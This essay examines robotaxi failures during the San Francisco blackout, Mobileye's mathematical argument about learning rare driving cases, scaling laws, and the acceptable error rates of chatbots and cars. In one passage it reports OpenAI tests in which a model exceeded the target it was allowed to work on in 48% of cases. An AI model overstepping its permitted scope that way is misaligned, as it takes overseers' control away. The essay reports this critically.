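A larger fleet needs fewer staff per car to handle independent failures. About 115 staff would protect a fleet of 8,000 cars as well as 20 protected a fleet of 800. But in a blackout, all 8,000 cars might need help at once. A company that reduces its staff per car as it grows could therefore provide better service on ordinary days while becoming less prepared for a citywide failure.

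Stalled robotaxis can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that photographs from the blackout show some Waymo cars trapped behind others. Staff might have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. A staff member could spend 30 seconds helping a car that still can't move because the one in front is also waiting for help.

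Human drivers also got stuck in traffic that night, and they make mistakes at dark signals, some of which cause crashes. But they didn't all need permission from the same small group of people to cross an intersection, so one overloaded office couldn't stop them all.

### Fewer questions and faster answers

After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Having cars send fewer requests for help is often more effective than hiring more people to answer them. In the 1,000-car example, if the update removed nine in ten requests, 25 staff would be busy instead of 250. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and given hotline dispatchers more training.

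Crossing without confirmation is also risky. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and Waymo's recall over police signals showed that its cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer. An update that reduces unnecessary confirmation requests could also remove a human check where the cars need one. Waymo would have to test the new behaviour at dark signals both with and without police present.

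California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can send an electronic order closing an area to driverless cars, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. The rules also require companies to report when their cars become immobilised, and set licensing and training standards for remote staff. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others were to follow over the next few months.

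The 30-second requirement addresses the city's long waits on hold, but Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in the San Francisco Fire Department, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters get through to them. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, so a car that is boxed in or waiting for help may remain in the area much longer. The power to close an area should be most useful before cars get stuck.

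On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing, ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported. The common cause this time was a crowd the company could have expected, and remote assistants could not recharge the cars that ran out of power. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes a federal lawmaker's proposal later that month for national standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

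A stopped car can be in danger from floodwater or from traffic on a snowy road. The San Francisco cases show that it can also be hard to decide when a stopped car should move again. In 2023, waiting for a human would probably have prevented the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian, though it would have blocked one lane for a short time. In 2025, so many Waymo cars were waiting for a human at once that they blocked streets across the city. A company could reasonably require human approval after a collision but not at every dark signal, because collisions are rare and usually unrelated, so few cars would be waiting at the same time.

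An earthquake would undermine that compromise. After the blackout, Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could put out the traffic lights while debris hit many cars at once, and each car might be unable to detect whether someone was underneath it. The cars might also be unable to call for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights.

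## Mobileye's argument that more data is too slow a cure for rare failures

Earthquakes, floods and citywide power cuts are so uncommon that even a large fleet rarely encounters them. Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who lead the Israeli company Mobileye, argue that recording more driving and training the software on it is far too slow a way to make self-driving cars safe. Mobileye sells driver assistance to carmakers and is developing self-driving systems with its own remedy for the problem, so it stands to gain if people accept the argument, but the argument is mathematical and readers can check it.

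### A rare failure barely changes the average

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its average loss, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the recorded answer. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic.

Suppose one scene in a million looks like this and the system gets it wrong every time, but gets only 0.1% of ordinary scenes wrong. Fixing the motorcyclist problem completely would lower the average error by one in a million. Cutting the error rate in ordinary scenes from 0.1% to 0.099% would lower it by ten in a million. Training therefore rewards a tiny improvement in ordinary driving ten times as much as fixing a failure that could kill someone whenever the scene occurs.

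### Why common scenes drown out rare ones

Training usually works by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes an example, works out how to change each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to bring the output closer to the recorded answer, and changes them all slightly. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) apply this method to an artificial problem in which 90% of the examples belong to one common type and the rest to many rare types.

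Each rare type has one right answer, while the common type has two, and each common example records one of them at random. Real driving is similarly ambiguous, since a driver behind a slow truck might reasonably overtake or stay back, but a recording shows only what one driver did.

Let p be the probability of a rare case and T the number of training steps. The case appears about pT times and pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so the signal is about pT.

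Meanwhile, the common examples keep pushing the weights too. Even after the network has learned that both answers are equally likely, one example pushes it towards overtaking and the next towards staying back. These pushes don't cancel exactly. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, and in the same way, T random pushes leave a net push of about √T. Only part of it affects the direction that matters for the rare case. If d values describe each scene, that part is about 1/√d of the whole, so the noise is about √(T/d). This gives:

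signal ÷ noise = pT ÷ √(T/d) = p × √(T × d)

The network can learn the rare case reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes:

T ≈ 1 ÷ (d × p²)

The table applies this to a case that makes up one example in a million, with d = 1,000.

| Training steps | Times the case has appeared (signal) | Noise | Signal ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 100 | 316 | 0.3 |
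| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The case first appears after about a million steps, but the network needs about a billion steps to learn it. A case ten times as rare needs 100 times as many steps. The noise matters only for cases rarer than one in d, here one in 1,000, because the network can learn more common cases almost as soon as they appear.

### From one rare case to the whole tail

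To turn this into a rate of improvement, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare cases follow Zipf's law, a pattern also found in word frequencies. The probability of the i-th most common case is then proportional to i^−β. With β = 1.25, the most common case is about 18 times as likely as the tenth.

Suppose the network has learned the i most common cases and fails on all the others. Its error, ε, is the combined probability of the cases it hasn't learned. Leaving out constants, the steps are:

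- The combined probability of all cases beyond rank i is ε ≈ i^−(β−1).
- The next case to learn has probability p ≈ i^−β, which equals ε^(β/(β−1)).
- Learning it takes T ≈ 1 ÷ (d × p²), or 1 ÷ (d × ε^(2β/(β−1))).

Rearranging the last line shows that the error falls in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). With β = 1.25, the exponent is −0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many steps, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 10²⁰ times as many. With β = 2, which means a thinner tail, the exponent is −0.25, and halving the error takes only 16 times as many.

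### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer trained by plain gradient descent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the deep networks in real cars do even worse.

Deep networks could also do better, because the artificial problem rules out any transfer between rare cases. The right answer for each rare type can be set at random, so learning one doesn't help with the next. On real roads, a network that has learned to stop for a fallen cyclist has probably learned something useful about a fallen motorcyclist.

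The noise may also fade during training. In the finished network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, each group of rare cases has its own hidden unit. Common examples switch that unit off, so they don't change its weights. The noise estimate therefore fits early training best, before the units have specialised, and the proof doesn't include an estimate of how long that takes. Engineers also usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which averages out some of the noise.

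Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the limits "information-theoretic", but in their own construction a program that simply stored its examples would learn each rare case the first time it appeared, because a single example contains the full answer. Zou, Gong and colleagues analyse the same kind of tail in *Effective Frontiers* (2026), but assume that a model learns a case after seeing it a fixed number of times. A case with probability p then takes about 1/p examples to learn, and the exponent becomes (β−1)/β, twice Mobileye's. With β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the error takes 32 times the data instead of 1,024. Rarity alone therefore makes learning slow, and the noise from ambiguous scenes makes it much slower.

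Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that companies already do a lot to strengthen the signal. Companies train networks to recognise labelled objects as well as to drive, select rare scenes from their recordings and simulate others. The argument applies most directly to a network that learns only by copying human drivers. Waymo's system, for example, has much more structure than such a network.

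### The exponents for language models

As evidence for an exponent of 0.1, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", a formula for how language models improve with size and data. They give its exponents as less than 0.1, but the original paper reports much higher ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

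N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. At an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold improvement takes about 10⁷ times the data instead of 10²⁰. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the formula to another collection of text and puts both exponents at about 0.35, which lowers the requirement to about 500,000 times the data.

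Mobileye's lower figure may come from including the 1.69 in the loss. No amount of data can remove that part, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. For a very large model, the formula gives a loss of 2.93 after a billion tokens and 1.87 after a trillion. A simple power law through those two points has an exponent of only about 0.07. But that curve can't be extended to a hundredfold improvement, because the total loss can't fall below 1.69.

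Even the figure of 10⁷ is far beyond anything researchers have measured. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the Chinchilla formula was fitted to small training runs, its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in size grew. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Even if the exponents had matched, Mobileye's explanation could still have been wrong.

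### What more data has done for driving models

Measurements on driving are more relevant than those on text. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks at the chipmaker NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving to predict, from camera images, the path the human driver would take over the next three seconds. With more training data, the error at the end of the predicted path fell towards a floor, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.4.

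The table compares this with the other exponents. It counts only the part of the error above any floor.

| Where the exponent comes from | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, measured at NVIDIA | 0.40 | 6 times | 100,000 times |
| Text, later refit | 0.35 | 7 times | 500,000 times |
| Text, Chinchilla | 0.28 | 12 times | 14 million times |
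| Theory, if a few sightings are enough (β = 1.25) | 0.2 | 32 times | 10 billion times |
| Theory, Mobileye (β = 1.25) | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

NVIDIA's progress still slowed. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the network's error by only 2.6%, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, and the researchers estimated that reducing it another 5% would take 273,000 more hours. At 8,192 hours, the error was only about 7% above the floor, so more data could reduce it only slightly. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours of data, which suggests that the floor was partly a limit of the smaller network.

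In simulated driving, extra data stopped helping once the network had trained on 256 hours, when the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km. The researchers attributed this partly to the network learning by copying human drivers. Because people mostly stay well inside their lane, the network had few examples of how to get back after drifting towards the edge.

Waymo found a more encouraging trend with far more data, 447,000 hours of human driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), failures in simulation kept falling as the researchers used more computing power for training. Their models had an easier task because they received the positions of lanes and road users instead of raw images. Failures also included drives in which the car made much more or less progress than the human driver, so the failure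 rate is not a collision rate.

Waymo's researchers divided their recordings into 541 million training examples. At the same number of examples per hour, the billion steps in the earlier example would require about 830,000 hours of driving if each step used a new example. Tesla claims its cars cover 200 million miles a day. If they average 30 mph, they would together do that much driving in about three hours. But a case 100 times as rare would need 10,000 times as much driving, which would take Tesla's cars more than three years to record.

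None of these averages measures how quickly a network learns rare cases. In NVIDIA's data, 92% of the driving was lane keeping. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) does break down simulated results by type of manoeuvre. Collisions while reversing disappeared after training on 5,000 scenes, but the results were erratic because there were so few reversing cases.

### The curse of rarity

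Four years before Mobileye, Liu and Feng (2022) described a similar problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, without assuming a particular shape for the tail. They divide training examples into safety-critical ones, which make up a fraction p, and normal ones, which on average no longer push the network in any direction. Averaging over all examples gives the right direction for improvement, but with a lot of noise. Counting only the critical examples gives the same direction and cuts the variance (a measure of the noise) by a factor of at least 1/p.

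If one example in a million is critical, ignoring the normal ones cuts the variance by a factor of a million. A program that uses every example would need a million times as many to find the direction equally well. In Mobileye's terms, removing the noise from normal examples could reduce the training needed from 1/(d·p²) towards 1/p, which is about when the case first appears.

The result depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy together in a network learning to drive. The first is that normal examples have stopped pushing the network, which happens only after it has learned ordinary driving. The second is that critical and normal examples push equally hard, which Liu and Feng expect to hold best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. They say in the 2024 version of their paper that neither assumption needs to hold exactly in practice.

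Finding the critical examples is also difficult. The network must learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the car did the right thing. As a car becomes safer, it also produces fewer failures to learn from.

### Searching for failures that have a name

Mobileye's remedy is to change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. "Scenario boosting" instead minimises the loss in the worst kind of scene:

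min over θ, max over s, of the average loss in scenario s

Here θ stands for the network's weights and s for a kind of scene, such as "motorcyclist lying in the road". In the earlier example, the error for that scene is 100%, so training would concentrate on it first, no matter how rare it is.

An older method, boosting, gives extra weight to individual examples that a model gets wrong. But it will also keep giving more weight to a mislabelled image. Scenario boosting avoids this by averaging over many versions of a scene, so one bad label has little effect.

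A program called Meteor looks for the scenes that the network handles worst. It starts with the network's errors and proposes a common cause, for example that the network fails to detect people unless their head, torso and legs are all visible. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood" and tests the network on the matching clips. If the network does much worse on those clips than on average, Meteor adds some of them to the training data. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) explains that a second program generates artificial video when there are too few real clips.

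The method can target only failures that Meteor can describe in words, such as those involving "people in yellow clothing". It might not be able to target a failure caused by an odd pattern of sensor noise. Some scenes also have a high loss even for a perfect driver, because several actions may be right or the hazard may be completely hidden. The worst-case objective therefore needs a limit, or the search for the worst scenario could keep returning to scenes where no training would help.

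Mobileye presented Meteor without giving error rates from before and after its use. The most useful figures would be error rates on examples of a failure recorded after the repair, along with a check that ordinary driving had not become worse.

### Training on rare scenes

Other companies have published rare scenes so that outside researchers can work on them. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20,000 clips from the robotaxi company Motional. A Gemini model rated recordings for difficulty, then people checked the hardest ones and rejected about 18%. Unusual objects, such as a street full of mannequins, count only if they change what the car does. The clips total 105 hours, about 1% of the 10,000 hours that Motional searched, according to Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*.

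Most of the clips come with written explanations of where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and what might have happened otherwise. Huang and colleagues tested one network design on rare scenes. It scored 52.6 out of 100 after training on an older dataset that doesn't focus on them, 65.0 after training on Motional's clips, and 73.1 when it also learned from the explanations. Much of the last gain came from driving more like the recorded human, while the part of the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 94.87 to 96.25.

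Training only on rare scenes may make a network worse at ordinary driving. On the older dataset's test, the network trained on Motional's clips scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for the one trained on the older data. The cameras and scoring also differ between the datasets, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to keep some ordinary driving in the training data, even if Liu and Feng's theorem makes discarding it look attractive.

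Waymo's public dataset of rare scenes, WOD-E2E, is smaller. Huang and colleagues list it at 22 hours, without object labels, maps or explanations. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours, so WOD-E2E is probably more useful for testing an end-to-end system than for training one from scratch. Baniodeh and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who trained on 30,000 hours of driving and found that increasing the share of rare scenes brought significant gains.

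### Models that reason in words

Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. They can do this partly because they already know a great deal about the world. Several companies hope to give cars similar knowledge by using models trained on text and images. These models can describe an unfamiliar scene in words before choosing what to do.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather, and tested models with and without reasoning on some of them. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.1, while the best model without reasoning averaged 3.5. Another reasoning model scored only 3.1. The models also differed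 in other ways, such as their training data, so reasoning may not explain all of Alpamayo 2's lead.

The planned path often contradicted the written reasoning. In one scene, the text described slowing down and steering slightly left around a closure, but the path went straight ahead at the same speed. Depending on the model, the path did not match the text in 50% to 97% of scenes. For eight of the ten models, following the text would have given better paths on average. The exceptions were two versions of Alpamayo, which were the best planners in the test.

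When the researchers stopped Alpamayo 2 from using its written reasoning, its score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. Similarly, a version of Huang and colleagues' model that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for one that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. Written explanations seem to help mainly as training material, and a car may gain little from writing them while it drives.

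### Better test scores and fewer crashes

None of these studies measured whether the gains reduced crashes on real roads. Both tests of rare scenes used recordings in which other road users can't react to the car, so they don't show what would happen after a planning mistake. Wagner and colleagues compared their score with results from interactive simulation and found a correlation of 0.59, so the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in those results. At NVIDIA, predictions kept improving long after simulated driving had stopped improving.

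Identifying a failure may not be enough to fix it. Waymo knew its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and updated its software in June 2026, but the cars entered closed lanes 11 more times that autumn.

A company could measure the effect of a repair by first installing it on a randomly chosen half of its fleet. If the repair made no difference and 11 different cars later entered closed lanes, the chance that all 11 had the old software would be 1 in 2,048. This test works for failures that happen every few days, but for something as rare as a motorcyclist lying in the road, even a company with a large fleet might wait years for enough cases.

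## How much error a chatbot and a car can be allowed

Chatbots make mistakes far more often than self-driving cars crash, yet people use them every day and usually come to no harm. The neural networks behind both rely on similar statistical methods. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who advised NHTSA on safety, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a language model "may give you nonsense" but a self-driving car "can kill you".

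A simple formula shows how much this difference matters:

expected harm = error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × harm done

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets a museum's opening hours wrong 12% of the time, half the users don't check, and a wasted trip costs $20. The expected harm is $1.20 per answer. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, a car with the same expected harm per decision could make one fatal error in about 8 million decisions.

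A car makes at least one decision a second, so at that error rate it would kill someone about every 2,300 hours, or every 72,000 miles at average speeds. American drivers cover roughly 1,400 times that distance per death. A car therefore has to be much safer per decision than a chatbot is per answer.

### What catches a mistake

A reader can take minutes or days to check a chatbot's answer. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so a passenger who notices a wrong decision rarely has time to correct it.

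People don't always check a chatbot's answers, even when they have time. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

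This may be because people usually sound less sure when they are guessing, while a chatbot can sound equally sure whether or not it is guessing. The essay *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving* makes this point and predicts that a pedestrian who sees a car moving confidently may similarly assume that it has detected them.

A user can also ask a chatbot to try again, and most bad text is easy to delete. A car can go back for an exit it missed, but it can't undo a left turn in front of a van, and any resulting injury may be permanent.

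People choose to use a chatbot and are usually the ones harmed by its wrong answers, but pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. In an AAA poll reported by Valley News, 54% of drivers said that sharing the road with fully autonomous cars would make them feel less safe. Human drivers also put bystanders at risk without their consent.

Finally, a chatbot can decline to answer, usually with little harm. A moving car has no equivalent, because braking can also cause a crash. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi turning left stopped in the middle of an intersection because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car hit it, and people in both cars were injured. Cummings writes that the robotaxi's original path was workable and that finishing the turn would have been better.

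### One death in 11 billion seconds

US roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026, or one per 98 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey* found that drivers covered an average of 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, or about 31 mph. At that speed, there is one death per 3.2 million hours of driving, approximately. Someone who drove an hour a day would take about 8,700 years to drive that many hours.

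If a driver makes one decision a second, that is one death in 11.4 billion decisions. The one-second interval is arbitrary, and a computer that updates its plan ten times a second would make ten times as many decisions. The death rate also varies with the season. It was 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2025 but 1.10 for the whole year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The full-year rate is one death per 91 million miles, or 10.6 billion seconds of driving.

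Trips are a more natural unit than seconds. The AAA figures imply an average trip of 25 minutes and just under 13 miles, so Americans make about 7.7 million trips for each death. That average includes drunk drivers, old cars and dangerous rural roads. A sober, careful driver in a modern car is considerably safer, so a robotaxi that only matched the average would make many passengers less safe.

### How often chatbots are wrong

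Chatbots are wrong much more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. In the latest results, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12% wrong. It answered the remaining 9% partially or not at all.

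Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% on the same test, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines the other 48, its hallucination rate is 4%. Since Carbon failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, it answered at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly. Fable's hallucination rate is more than 50%, even though it answers more questions correctly, because it more often guesses instead of declining.

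So a chatbot can reduce its errors by refusing more often, which a car in traffic can't easily do. Chatbots are also becoming more accurate. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement to 67 probably understates the progress.

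The test uses deliberately difficult questions. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots a set of 22 questions that were more ordinary. Its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable, but some were out of date, and some presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot could also answer the same question differently on different days.

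Chatbots can make more errors in long conversations. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, made unsupported claims in about 30% of cases when it could search the web and 60% when it couldn't. Errors became more common later in a conversation because the model built on its earlier mistakes.

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

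AI agents carry out whole tasks, such as fixing a program, instead of answering a single question. The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task it should complete successfully half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times in five.

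A model's horizon falls sharply as the required success rate rises. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, and the table extends a curve of this kind drawn through GPT-5's two published figures.

| Required success rate | Length of task, in human working time |
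|---|---|
| 50% (published) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% (published) | 25 minutes |
| 90% (extended curve) | 9 minutes |
| 99% (extended curve) | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% (extended curve) | 2 seconds |

The table's last rows are rough. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the table still shows how misleading a 50% horizon is for work that has to succeed almost every time.

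Newer agents can do much more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best public models' 50% horizon at up to 27 hours and finds that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. If so, the 99% horizon would take about two and a half years to reach the current 50% horizon.

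Retrying helps AI agents less than it would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 50% chance of success per attempt, six attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A self-driving car may likewise misread a particular type of road closure every time it encounters one.

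Agents also do worse on real work than on test tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

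### Harmless driving errors and dangerous conversations

Comparing a chatbot's 12% error rate with one death in 11 billion seconds of driving exaggerates the difference, because most driving errors don't kill anyone. If drivers make one mistake an hour, they make 3.2 million mistakes for each death. Driving is fairly safe mainly because something almost always prevents a mistake from causing harm. For example, other drivers brake, pedestrians step back, and lanes are wider than cars.

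Robotaxis benefit from this too. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026, and none of these incidents led to a collision. The cars can also ask for help when they have time. At the rate of 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles in California, a car would need help on about 6% of trips of average American length. An AI agent that needed help on 6% of its tasks would be impressive but not extraordinary. Unlike such an agent, a robotaxi must almost never make a dangerous mistake on the other 94% of trips, or before help arrives.

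A blizzard makes errors more common and shrinks the safety margins. Drifting 40 centimetres to one side usually does no harm on a wide, dry road, but on the mountain road without a shoulder it could put a wheel over the edge. If a storm makes errors ten times as common and each error ten times as likely to cause a crash, the expected harm per mile rises a hundredfold, provided the crashes are as severe as before. A low crash rate in ordinary traffic can therefore be a poor guide to how safe a car is in snow.

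Some conversations are also far more dangerous than a question about a museum. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine in 1% of its answers, a fifth of those errors go unnoticed, and each unnoticed error does harm equivalent to $100,000 on average. The expected harm is $200 per answer, about 170 times as much as in the museum example, despite the much lower error rate. A user who acts on a wrong financial answer can also lose money and may not be able to recover it. Major models failed on 57% of the financial questions in a test reported by Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.

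A user in crisis has even less protection. Someone thinking of suicide may be alone and in no state to question an answer, and a refusal could leave them without help. Refusing is then no safer than a car stopping in the middle of an intersection. These conversations are rare, but they add up. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 100,000 involved someone in danger, a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a week would have 10,000 of them. Even if it responded acceptably in 99% of these, 100 people would get a bad response every week.

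An agent that acts without review has no human reader to catch its errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on writing code and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. Installing a nonexistent package usually fails, which exposes the mistake. But an attacker can publish a malicious package under a name that models often invent. A programmer might notice the unfamiliar name, but an agent with permission to install packages could run the attacker's code within seconds.

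AI agents can also exceed their instructions. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a test would need tens of thousands of cases to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000.

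In his 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that unusual cases are a weakness of both self-driving cars and language models. He contrasted them with the Boeing 747 he was flying on, whose autopilot did most of the flying while a human crew supervised. This arrangement works much better for a plane at cruising altitude, where the crew often has minutes to deal with a problem, than for a car, whose driver may have only seconds to take over. An AI agent could often wait for a human to approve an important step, although reviewing every step would remove much of the benefit of using the agent.

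### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Engineers can't calculate how low a death rate should be. In a 2018 study, Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues surveyed 499 people. They asked some whether they would accept human-driven cars at various levels of risk, asked others the same about self-driving cars, and compared how many people accepted each level. Security Magazine (2018) reported that respondents tolerated self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half wanted the risk to be a hundredth of what it was on the roads at the time.

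At four to five times the safety of current US driving, self-driving cars would have one death per 390 to 490 million miles, and at a hundred times, one per 9.8 billion miles. Liu told Security Technology that some regulators had suggested allowing self-driving cars once they were twice as safe as the average driver, but that this might not be enough for most people to give up control.

One explanation is that people demand more safety from things they can't control. A driver can slow down in the rain or stay at home, while a passenger in a robotaxi depends on the company's decisions. Most drivers also believe they are better than average, so a car described as "safer than the average driver" may sound less safe than their own driving. Some of them must be wrong, but those who never drive drunk or exhausted do face a lower risk than average.

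People may also distrust self-driving cars because the technology is unfamiliar. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, written before Waymo launched its taxi service, cites an AAA survey in which 85% of baby boomers and 73% of millennials said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, so many people evidently accept the cars once they can use them. But riders choose to get in, so their willingness is weak evidence of what pedestrians would accept.

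### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

The research organisation RAND has argued that waiting for nearly flawless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths. Human drivers kill people every day, so even a slightly safer replacement saves lives as soon as people use it. Companies can also improve the cars faster once they are on the road.

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the country's driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year, or about 3,300 if they were 90% safer.

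These figures also show that releasing cars early could backfire. The 10% safer car takes nine years to save as many lives as the 90% safer car saves in one. If an early release caused a scandal that delayed the better car by a year, the delay would cancel nine years of benefit. Cruise is a partial example, since GM stopped funding its robotaxis 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo kept expanding, so the crash didn't hold back the whole industry.

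An early release would also help the cars improve mainly in common situations, since even a large fleet seldom meets the rare ones.

A lower average can also hide new kinds of harm. A human driver who had just hit someone would be unlikely to pull over with that person trapped under the car. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from driving to the software, where a mistake can go unnoticed until the right conditions trigger it. It may then affect many cars at once.

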